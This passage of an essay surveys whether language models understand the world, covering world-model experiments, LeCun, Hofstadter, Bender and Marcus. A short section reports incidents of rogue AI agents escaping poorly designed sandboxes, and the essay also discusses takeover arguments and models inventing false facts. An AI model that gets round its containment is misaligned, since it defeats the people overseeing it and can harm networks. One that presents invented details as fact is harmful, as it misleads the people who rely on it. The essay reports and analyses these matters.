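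Their main test used the streets of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 connections. They turned each taxi ride into text that gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southeast. Some models trained on the shortest routes, some on shortest routes with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and some on random routes. The models looked impressive at first, because nearly every next turn they predicted was legal and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new journeys.

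Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models recognized when two routes had led to the same place. If both routes reach the same corner and the taxi's destination is the same, the same onward routes should be possible after each. A perfect model scores 1. The model trained on random wandering scored 0.5, and the others scored 0.1 or less. They also forced detours on the models. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-route model's share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 66 percent, and with a 10 percent chance it fell to 6 percent.

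The researchers drew the map with impossible streets from the wandering model's routes. To test whether a few mistakes could have produced it, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and got a much better map. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa concluded that the model had no real conception of Manhattan.

This now looks wrong for the wandering model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the model and showed that the model uses it. When they changed its internal activity to represent the taxi at a different corner near the destination, it picked the right turn from the new corner in 93 percent of 200 tests. Without the change, it never did. Its mistakes come mostly from losing track of the taxi's location. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the current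 corner weakens and signals for other corners interfere with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

By contrast, very little of the city can be read from the internal activity of the models trained on shortest routes, as the table shows.

| Routes used in training | Score on the same-place test (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid journeys with a 75 percent chance of a forced detour at each turn (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections readable with at least 90 percent accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) |
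|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0 percent | 12.7 percent |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0 percent | 17.1 percent |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 51 percent | 99.6 percent |

All three kinds of model learned only from sequences of symbols, so such training can produce a world model if the sequences cover enough of the world. That counts against the strong form of LeCun's second step. But the research also gives some support to his alternative, JEPA. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach, training models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues compared a model of this kind with one of the same size trained only to predict turns. They could recover 95 percent of the street connections they tested from the first model and 82 percent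 from the second.

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict planets' orbits very accurately, but Isaac Newton found the law of gravity that explains them and applies to much else. In a follow-up experiment, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model that predicts as well as Kepler would also learn what Newton knew. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

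They then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). It found the correct law every time for a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

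The comparison is a little unfair. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the model had little chance to learn that mass from the orbits, even though the force depends on it. But this can't fully explain the errors, because the distance was visible in the data and three of the five formulas leave it out.

These were small models that researchers had trained from scratch on one kind of data. A chatbot, by contrast, has been trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also tested some ordinary language models on a puzzle about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on a version of the same-place test, in which different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible. So a language model of that period could get the answers right without keeping consistent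 track of the situation. New tests would be needed to show whether newer models still do this.

### The mathematics of 2026

Meanwhile, models have done things that few people would have expected from systems that only imitate their training data. On 6 October 2026, six days before LeCun spoke in Seoul, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. In November, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified the proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

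LeCun's explanation in Seoul, Nam reports, was that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics. "Predictable" is an odd word for a proof that people had failed to find for years. He may mean that mathematics has exact rules and a computer can check whether each step follows them. A model can then make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work, whereas a plan for clearing a table is harder to check.

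On that reading, his claim about the physical world still holds. His claim that language models lack reasoning and planning is much harder to defend, because a long proof requires both, at least in the behavioural sense. The proofs also limit what one can conclude from the planet result. A small model's failure to discover Newton's law is evidence about what models learn by default from sequence prediction, but not about the most a large model can discover.

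Some mathematicians worry that new results may no longer bring new understanding. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, issued a joint statement on AI. *AI의 정답 대량생산, 학문 토대 훼손* (진, 2026) reports that they described famous unsolved problems as lighthouses by which the field had measured its understanding. Solving one used to mean that somebody had understood something new. When a model produces the solution, people may have to understand it afterwards, as they did with the Aaronson–Ambainis proof.

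### From "superficial" to "preventable"

LeCun has taken some of this into account. In Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In 2023 he told Ng that the models' understanding of reality was "very superficial". In 2024 he listed reasoning among the things they lacked and made no exception for either field.

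The exception for software matters a great deal for the risk because an agent acts by writing and running code. A system that is capable with software but ignorant of the physical world has the abilities it would need to cause trouble on a computer network, and LeCun has yet to explain why that ignorance would stop it.

His explanation for why models do not understand the world has also changed. In 2023 he blamed training almost entirely on text. By October 2026, 金融界 reports, he accepted that language models learn effectively from text, images and video, but said they still had no reliable grasp of cause and effect in the physical world. In Seoul he still used household chores and self-driving cars as examples, as he had in 2023.

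He also still holds that fear is premature. 박 quotes him saying that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that an AI takeover is science fiction. He added that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system couldn't suddenly appear and take over. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet.

The biggest change in LeCun's argument is that he relies more on engineering. When Forlini asked about recent incidents with rogue agents, including the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face, he called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a program. He was already saying in 2019 that designers could make AI systems safe, and the questions he gets have also changed, since there were no such incidents to ask about in 2023. But his answer now depends on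 companies containing their agents properly rather than on models being too ignorant to do harm, because a system that could do no harm would not need a sandbox, and he told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

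## Douglas Hofstadter: a sceptic who came to fear language models

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a view of language models much like LeCun's. That June he wrote that there were no concepts behind the fluent prose of OpenAI's GPT-3 and that machine consciousness was at least decades away. A year later he said that he thought about AI practically all the time and that it terrified him.

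Hofstadter had never doubted that a machine could, in principle, think. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize, grew out of a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved around 1931. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had designed a formal system for mathematics that was meant to keep statements from referring to themselves. Gödel gave every formula in the system a number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about formulas. He then constructed a statement that amounts to "I am not provable in this system". Hofstadter believes that something similar happens in a brain. Molecules that have no understanding produce activity that, at a higher level, represents the brain itself, and he thinks this "strange loop" is what makes an "I".

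### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

Hofstadter explained his doubts about GPT-3 in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay for *The Economist*. He and a colleague, David Bender, had invented questions that nobody who understood the words would try to answer. One was "When was Egypt transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge?" GPT-3 replied "on October 13, 2017". It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a grain of salt dropped on the Andromeda galaxy would break it into infinitely many parts. It did not object to any of the nine questions he printed.

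Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea. He thought most people missed this because they asked questions whose answers were already in public text. He accepted that a network that could also see, hear and act might one day form flexible concepts and recognise an absurd question. He wrote that, to be conscious, a system would have to know itself as well as people know themselves. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Scott Aaronson recalls email debates from the same period in which Hofstadter was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

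GPT-3 gave a date for moving Egypt across the bridge, so it did badly on the second condition in Leyton-Brown and Shoham's later definition of understanding, which is to avoid ridiculous answers. But that definition also gives common questions more weight, and people rarely ask questions like this one. Nine questions chosen to trip a model can expose a gap in its understanding without showing how large the gap is.

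*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple variation. Its author first told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense, then flipped a coin each time to decide whether to ask a real question or a silly one. GPT-3 reliably told them apart on the first attempt. The author also pointed out that one of Hofstadter's questions, about the record for walking across the English Channel, was not complete nonsense, since a Sudanese refugee had nearly managed it in 2015. (He used the tunnel.)

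Commenters disagreed about what this proved. One found that GPT-3 also replied "yo be real" when asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, so it seemed to be confusing nonsense with questions it couldn't answer. Another argued that the warning made the nonsense too easy to spot. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so without a warning a model should treat a question as almost certainly sensible. The commenter guessed that the chance of nonsense was 1 in 10,000 without the warning and 1 in 3 with it. On those figures, to reach 80 percent confidence that a question is nonsense, a model with the warning needs evidence eight times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. Without the warning, it needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely. A simple clue, such as the fact that "Obama" and "prime number" rarely occur together, might be enough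 with the warning but not without it.

Commenters on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* reported that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, handled Hofstadter's questions properly without the warning, and a user who tried some of them on GPT-4 in 2023 found that it got them right too. The earlier blunders were therefore a poor guide to what language models could become, though the correct answers don't prove that the newer models have concepts. Models trained since then may well have been trained on the essay, so new nonsense questions would make a better test.

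### What collapsed in 2023

In the 1960s Hofstadter wrote a program that produced grammatical sentences by choosing words at random. Some were funny and some sounded fairly meaningful, and he wondered what made his own sentences different. He concluded that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world, coherently and over a long time, which his program's words did not do.

In *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview with Amy Jo Kim for her podcast, posted on 29 June 2023, he said he felt he now had to grant that the words of systems like ChatGPT had meaning. But meaning implies ideas, he reasoned, ideas imply thinking, and thinking brings some degree of consciousness. He described this as a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the models were. He called the claim that such systems understand nothing "a misleading and misled opinion".

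The first step of this argument needs more support than he gave it. A thermometer tracks the temperature coherently for years, and few people would say that it has ideas. Presumably a system's symbols have to track many things and relate them to one another to count as ideas, which would bring Hofstadter close to Hinton's picture of meaning as overlapping features. Hofstadter still saw plenty of mistakes. He told Kim about a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false for *n* = 1. In 2022 he had taken blunders like this as signs that there was no understanding behind the prose, but now he treated them as faults that were becoming rarer.

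The *New York Times* columnist David Brooks was so surprised by the interview that he telephoned Hofstadter. In his column of 13 July 2023, *'Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed'*, Brooks wrote that Hofstadter regards intelligence as the ability to find the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy. For example, if a columnist hears that a friend hasn't read his column and replies that he never wanted the friend to read it anyway, a listener ignores nearly every detail and thinks of sour grapes. Hofstadter told Brooks that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier but was now doing it all the time, and asked how anyone could say that it lacked understanding. Brooks objected that chatbots were piggybacking on human thought and had never learned anything from joy or loss. He still believed this afterwards, but "a lot less fervently".

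Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. He had learned to program when a single typing error could ruin a program, and he thought of AI as the art of making rigid machines behave fluidly. He expected that to take hundreds of years, and he told Kim that even then he imagined machines approaching the human level but never passing it. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, translated between languages and began to write poetry.

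The design of the new systems surprised him as well. Language models are feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction, from input to output. Brains are full of loops, and Hofstadter had spent his career arguing that a particular kind of loop makes a self. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a one-way network, and that this showed he was naive.

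He may have conceded too much. A model runs in one direction for each token, but each new token feeds into the next run, so the whole system works a little like a person who thinks by writing notes and rereading them. Aaronson does not count this as self-reference, however. He writes in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (Aaronson, 2026) that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into them. They can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can, but this ability emerged as a by-product. If he is right, intelligence does not need the kind of architecture that many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* expected, though the book could still be right about what makes a self.

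### Being destroyed and being surpassed

Hofstadter's fear in the interview was partly a fear of extinction. He said it was unclear whether AI systems would destroy humanity, but that this was "certainly conceivable". He didn't describe how it would happen or offer anything like Hinton's premise that such systems would seek control to achieve their goals.

He said much more about being surpassed. He told Kim that even if AI systems harm nobody, they could make humanity a very small phenomenon beside something far more intelligent, which people would understand no better than cockroaches understand people. Part of him expected this within five years and part of him within 20. He could accept people handing over to their successors over several centuries, but not over a few years. He also said he felt inferior to systems that know so much more and work so much faster, and that it almost seemed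 right for them to eclipse people, who constantly forget things, mix them up and contradict themselves.

The two dangers call for different remedies. Successful alignment, or LeCun's guardrails if they worked, would prevent an AI system from deliberately wiping people out. Neither would stop a well-behaved system from being better than people at everything they are proud of. Someone who fears that can only hope that developers slow down or stop, and Hofstadter doubted that they could. When Kim asked what else had frightened so many intelligent people, Hofstadter immediately answered "Fire", and added that people might already have set the forest on fire.

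For Hofstadter, being surpassed by AI is a real loss even if everybody stays healthy and safe. It doesn't fit any of the usual categories of AI risk, and many people would not call it a danger. Computers play chess better than people do, for example, and people still play it.

### Fakery in the first person

Hofstadter took a very different tone in *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University* (Hofstadter, 2023), which *The Atlantic* published a week before the interview appeared. He attacked Indiana University for encouraging staff to use chatbots to draft lesson plans and emails, and called chatbots "a grave menace to our entire culture and society". He also wrote that, as far as he could tell, they had not understood any of their input "in the way that an intelligent human being would".

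A second *Atlantic* essay followed in early July. A reader had sent Hofstadter a text in which GPT-4, writing in the first person as Hofstadter, explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called it "a travesty from top to bottom", according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). GPT-4 had no access to his memories, and the true story was full of accidents. While drafting the book, he wrote a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise and, on a whim, typed the word "fugue" at the top. It wasn't a fugue, but the word gave him the idea of writing dialogues that did have the structure of Bach's music.

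He therefore thought it a deep mistake to treat chatbots, which have "never had a single experience in the real world outside of text", as perfectly reliable authorities about that world. He warned that if people make this mistake often enough and it becomes widely accepted, it will undermine the nature of truth on which society rests. This danger comes from over-reliance and does not require superhuman intelligence.

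Hofstadter's two fears, of superior machines and of fake text, can be read as consistent, although these statements seem to conflict at first. One reader who compared the interview with the first *Atlantic* essay wondered whether the interview was a deepfake. Hofstadter denied that models understand as an intelligent person does, which leaves room for some other kind of understanding, and he told Kim that the new systems were very different from human minds. He also told her that they still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but might very soon be far more intelligent. So people could be trusting AI too much in 2023 and be outclassed by it in 2030. He also presented fakery as only part of the threat. In a passage that Mill (2023) quotes in *Hofstadter on LLMs*, he called the models threatening to humanity "partly because" they were flooding the world with it.

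Even on this reading, Hofstadter's July essay conflicts with what he told Kim, by his own account of meaning. In the essay he described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed", and words that come out at random do not track anything. The simplest explanation is that he exaggerated in the essay because the imitation had offended him.

The two fears should also change differently as models improve. More accurate models would be safer to consult about the world, though people might check them less, while further improvement would bring models closer to surpassing humans. Accuracy would do little about the imitation, because even if GPT-4 had got every detail of the book's history right, Hofstadter would not have written the text.

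### The fear that came before ChatGPT

Hofstadter was afraid of AI long before 2023, so it would be misleading to call all this a reversal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who did her doctorate under him, opens her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) with a meeting at Google in May 2014. Hofstadter told about 20 of the company's engineers that he was "terrified" by what they were doing. Many of them had gone into AI because of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and Mitchell thought they looked mystified.

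Hofstadter had predicted in the book that only a program with general intelligence would be able to beat anyone at chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, and he admitted to the engineers that he had been "dead wrong". A program called EMI, which composed music in the style of Chopin, upset him far more. At the Eastman School of Music he had an audience listen to two mazurkas and guess which was by Chopin and which by EMI, and many of the music faculty guessed wrong.

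As Mitchell understood him, he was afraid that creativity and emotion would prove too easy to produce. He told her that if a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about". He also feared that machines would leave his children "in the dust", a phrase he nearly repeated in 2023, but in 2014 he strongly doubted that this would happen soon. Between 2022 and 2023 he greatly changed his estimate of the models and of the time remaining, but he had already felt the dread. Even in the *Economist* essay, he remarked that he had never expected "(or wished)" to see what neural networks could do.

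Mitchell heard this firsthand but did not come to share Hofstadter's alarm. She argued on LeCun's side in the Munk Debate the day *The Atlantic* published Hofstadter's essay about his university.

### His letter of 2025

Hofstadter has since sounded more sceptical again, at least about consciousness. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* reports that in July 2025 Gary Marcus published a letter Hofstadter had sent to a reader who believed a chatbot had become conscious. Hofstadter had received dozens of similar emails, many full of excited passages about recursion that chatbots had written. In the letter, which Marcus reprints in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Hofstadter called such passages empty, wrote that "the glibness is the giveaway" and warned the reader about the ELIZA effect.

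Hofstadter was judging one kind of text, and a model might write empty prose about its soul and still reason well about something else. But he also set a stricter condition than he had in 2023. Being an "I", he wrote, is about having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death. A system that has only read about these things could not meet that condition, however accurately it describes the world. As an example of what he would count as evidence of real thinking, he attached a piece based on a passage in his 1997 book *Le Ton beau de Marot*. He noted that every language model had already read it. A model could therefore imitate it, which makes it less useful as a test.

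Hofstadter did not discuss danger in the letter, and doubts about consciousness need not have made him less afraid. A system could destroy humanity without being an "I". He could also still fear being surpassed, though not for his 2023 reason, that machines were becoming minds greater than ours. His fear could instead resemble his earlier fear of EMI, whose music could pass for Chopin's even though the program had no mind.

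## Bender, Gebru and Marcus: models are dangerous because they do not understand

The linguist Emily Bender agrees with LeCun that language models don't understand what they write, and she isn't worried about superintelligence either. But she thinks the lack of understanding is dangerous in itself, because the models write well enough that people take them for speakers who mean something. Gary Marcus has a similar view of the models, but he worries mainly that companies are giving unreliable systems access to the rest of the world.

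### The octopus and the bear

Bender set out the premise with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). The paper defines meaning as a link between language and something outside it. A speaker has a purpose, or "communicative intent", such as getting somebody to open a window, and chooses words to convey it. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents, meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a collection of pairs (e, i) that match an expression with an intent it can evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contains expressions but no intents, so they conclude that it can't learn how the two connect, however much text it is trained on.

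They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict very accurately how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A accepts the reply because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear later chases her, she begs for advice on making a weapon from a couple of sticks, all she has, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019,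 and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

A current chatbot would give A sensible advice about fending off the bear. The octopus had overheard only two people chatting, while a model's training text includes a lot about bears and sticks, written by people who knew about them. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They could say that the tests still aren't sensitive enough, but they presented the bear attack as a test that such a system would fail.

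Their argument also applies less directly to current systems. They imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen what any program does when it runs. Developers now let models run code and learn from the results. They also train models on images and on people's ratings, which carry at least some information about what a person wanted. Most chatbots therefore don't fit the definition of a language model that the argument depends on, though the argument may still be right about models trained only to predict text.

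### From fluent text to an arrest

The following year Bender turned from what models lack to the harm this could do. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that a language model is like a parrot because it stitches together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. Timnit Gebru, Bender's best-known co-author, had co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI until a dispute over the paper ended her job there in December 2020.

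Bender and her colleagues also argue that a model's text seems coherent because readers make it so, which is how they explain what others call the ELIZA effect. To interpret what somebody says, people form a rough idea of what that person believes and wants, and of what knowledge they share. They do the same with a book by a stranger, and they can't easily stop when the text comes from a machine. Readers also tend to assume that someone will answer for what a text says, but when a model produces it, there may be no such person.

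The paper's clearest example of harm is a machine translation error. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The software translated this as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. When a translation is clumsy, readers can at least see that something may be wrong. Bender and colleagues cite research showing that a translation's fluency affects how adequate people think it is, and they expect large models to remove the remaining warning signs from longer passages.

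They also worry about prejudice. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of the site's American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. A model trained on such pages can repeat their stereotypes, and people can spread the resulting text, which later models can train on. Extremists could also use a model to fill a message board with posts from apparent supporters, so that a potential recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people.

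Some of these dangers don't depend on a lack of understanding. People who understand language repeat stereotypes, and a model would be more useful to an extremist if it understood potential recruits. The arrest fits the argument best, but even there the argument requires only that fluent text can be badly wrong without the reader noticing. Someone could agree with Hinton that models understand and still accept this warning. The stronger premise, that models don't understand, also implies that such errors will persist, because training on more text won't supply the missing meaning.

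### Superintelligence as a distraction

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise superintelligence and people who fear it both exaggerate what the technology can do. They say both groups draw attention away from what companies are already doing with it.

Bender had debated whether models understand that March with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". According to *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), an account by the Computer History Museum, which hosted the debate, she said that a chatbot makes sense only because the people talking to it make sense of it. She called the claim that models understand extraordinary, and said that nobody could verify it while companies hid the training data. She won't use the term "artificial intelligence" and calls what the systems do "automation".

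Bubeck said that understanding is in the eye of the beholder, meaning that people should question a system at length and judge for themselves. Bender and her colleagues had written almost exactly the same thing about coherence in 2021, but they meant that readers were fooling themselves. Bubeck also agreed with them that test scores do not show understanding. He suggested asking whether a chatbot had helped its user understand something. He added that people would not accept a model's mathematical breakthrough until they fully understood it, though the proof assistant Lean can now certify a proof before anyone understands it.

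Bubeck found it plausible that there could be artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work, while Bender objected to the assumption that it must be coming. She recommended refusing synthetic text in education, healthcare and law, where she said it can look like a quick fix but is worse than nothing. That is surely true of some uses, such as invented precedents in a legal brief. But it is too strong as a general rule, because whether synthetic text is worse than nothing depends on how often it is wrong and on what people would otherwise have had.

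The charge of distraction is partly about capability and partly about attention. The capability claim is that models understand nothing and a system must understand a lot to take control from people, so time spent on that danger is wasted. But the proofs and rogue agents of 2026 suggest that models can become very capable whether or not they understand in Bender's sense. The claim about attention could be true even if the danger is real, since companies might well prefer to discuss a future machine rather than the working conditions of the people who label their data.

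### Gary Marcus and mediocre AI

Marcus rejected this kind of ranking in his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, he argued, but that is no reason to stop working on sepsis. He wrote the essay after Hinton said it was "not inconceivable" that AI might wipe out humanity, a phrase Marcus thought was exactly right. He still agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to general intelligence, and he didn't expect machines to improve themselves rapidly any time soon.

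Marcus was worried about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that can act on the world. He argued that power matters more than intelligence, and that power often depends on access. An idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. His example of growing access was Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software.

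Marcus also feared what criminals and terrorists would do with the models. AI-generated propaganda might help to start a nuclear war, or terrorists might spread a pathogen worse than the Covid-19 virus. He had mentioned on Twitter a 1 percent chance of disaster, but explained that this was a thought experiment and that nobody knew the real figure, except that it wasn't zero.

The essay does not distinguish between harm from error and harm from misuse. A lack of understanding makes a system more dangerous to someone who relies on it, but it ought to make the system less useful to a terrorist, who needs instructions that work. Fraud is an exception, since a scammer who sends a million messages can succeed even if many of them are nonsense.

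Marcus signed the open letter that month calling for a pause in AI development. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that he did not sign the statement on extinction that many AI researchers and executives signed in May. In June he said extinction scenarios were not very concrete and did not much concern him "at least for now". The Taipei Times (2023) quoted him as saying that the more general problem was building systems without very good control over them, which posed many risks but "maybe not literally existential" ones.

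Marcus's view of extinction has hardened since then. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied that people did not need to worry about that scenario. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over, or will be soon. He also wrote that he had never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligent machine could kill every last person, even if it tried. He had made a similar objection a year earlier in a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about extinction by AI, though he took the book seriously.

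This argument has little to do with whether models understand. Marcus grants that superintelligence will presumably come eventually, but he argues that AI lacks a motive to kill everybody and that doing so would be hard. A critic could therefore accept everything he says about language models and still disagree with him about extinction.

He has also moved closer to Bender and Hanna. In 2023 he wrote that criticising people for focusing on the "wrong risks" wasn't helping anybody. By 2026 he said that a decade of talk about doom had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. The two statements are compatible if the talk itself does harm, but that depends on the talk having drawn in investors, and the prospect of large profits would attract them anyway.

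Marcus has become more dismissive of the risk of extinction, but he still expects serious harm from AI systems that companies can't properly control. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported on 5 October that Marcus expected AI to cause deaths. Marcus considered self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient, and warned that they left infrastructure vulnerable.

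### Henrietta the chicken

Marcus and Hinton disagree about how to interpret the facts that language models invent. ChatGPT once confidently stated that Marcus had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He doesn't, and he suspects that the model confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*.

Hinton prefers to call such inventions confabulations, and says that people produce them all the time. In a talk in Toronto, he used Marcus as an example. He said Marcus believed that neural networks paste together text from the web, but the networks store only weights, so Marcus was making up a story about how they work. Because the networks store no text, they have to reconstruct what they have learned, and they can make mistakes when they do.

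Marcus answered that "pastiche" was an analogy and that he had never said networks literally store text. He also pointed out that models can reproduce long passages almost word for word, as the *New York Times* showed with a hundred examples in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Both men are right about storage, because weights are not text but a model can sometimes use them to reproduce a text very closely.

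Hinton and Marcus's more important disagreement is about whether models make the same kind of error as people. Marcus wrote that people forget where they put their keys but rarely invent things wholesale. He overstates this, since psychologists have led people to remember entire childhood events that never happened. But he is right that similar mistakes can have quite different causes. Hinton's comparison shows that a system can confabulate and still understand, because people do, but it doesn't show that models understand.

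Inventing a pet chicken for Gary Marcus doesn't show much about whether a model understands. It could know what chickens and pets are and still have a poor sense of what it knows about Marcus, which is the failure that matters to someone who relies on the answer.

Such inventions still occur. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote scenes from a real person's life for 60 sampled days. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had only a writing prompt and a quotation for each day, every scene they wrote failed a check against the person's records. That is hardly surprising, because the models had so few facts that they almost had to invent details. It is more worrying that 83.3 percent of the scenes still failed after the researchers supplied the records.

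### Measuring the gap between fluency and reliable use

If Marcus is right that models go wrong in unfamiliar ways, exams written for humans may miss their mistakes, because those exams assume familiar ones. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can find the mistake with a question or two. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a definition in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

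An interpretation of a concept classifies each relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of that concept. A set of questions is a "keystone" if any person who answers all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation. An exam built for people is therefore a valid test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

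The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then tested how well each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and just as often when asked to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example was genuine more than a quarter of the time, while random guessing would have been wrong half the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

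In another test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. But when models wrote new questions on a concept, answered them and graded the answers, o3-mini did worse, scoring 0.66 on a similar scale to GPT-4o's 0.46. The two tests rank the same models in opposite orders, so they probably don't both measure a single thing called understanding.

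Mancoridis and colleagues also assume that a person who can define a concept can use it, but some students can recite a definition without being able to apply it. The researchers partly answer this objection by also requiring models to get some examples right. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on later tasks. The researchers give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but no scores from people on the same tasks. The study is good evidence that a correct definition from a model of 2024 or early 2025 was a poor guide to whether it could apply the concept.

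*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models on much easier questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one starting question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues wrote each starting question so that people could answer it with common sense or ordinary perception. They kept it only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and a failure would look absurd.

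The table shows how the best five of the 18 models did.

| What counts as success | Result for the top five models |
|---|---|
| A correct answer on a single try | 96 to 98 percent |
| At least one success in a family over several tries | 100 percent |
| Consistent success across repeated tries and variations | 85.8 percent on average (80.5 to 92.4) |

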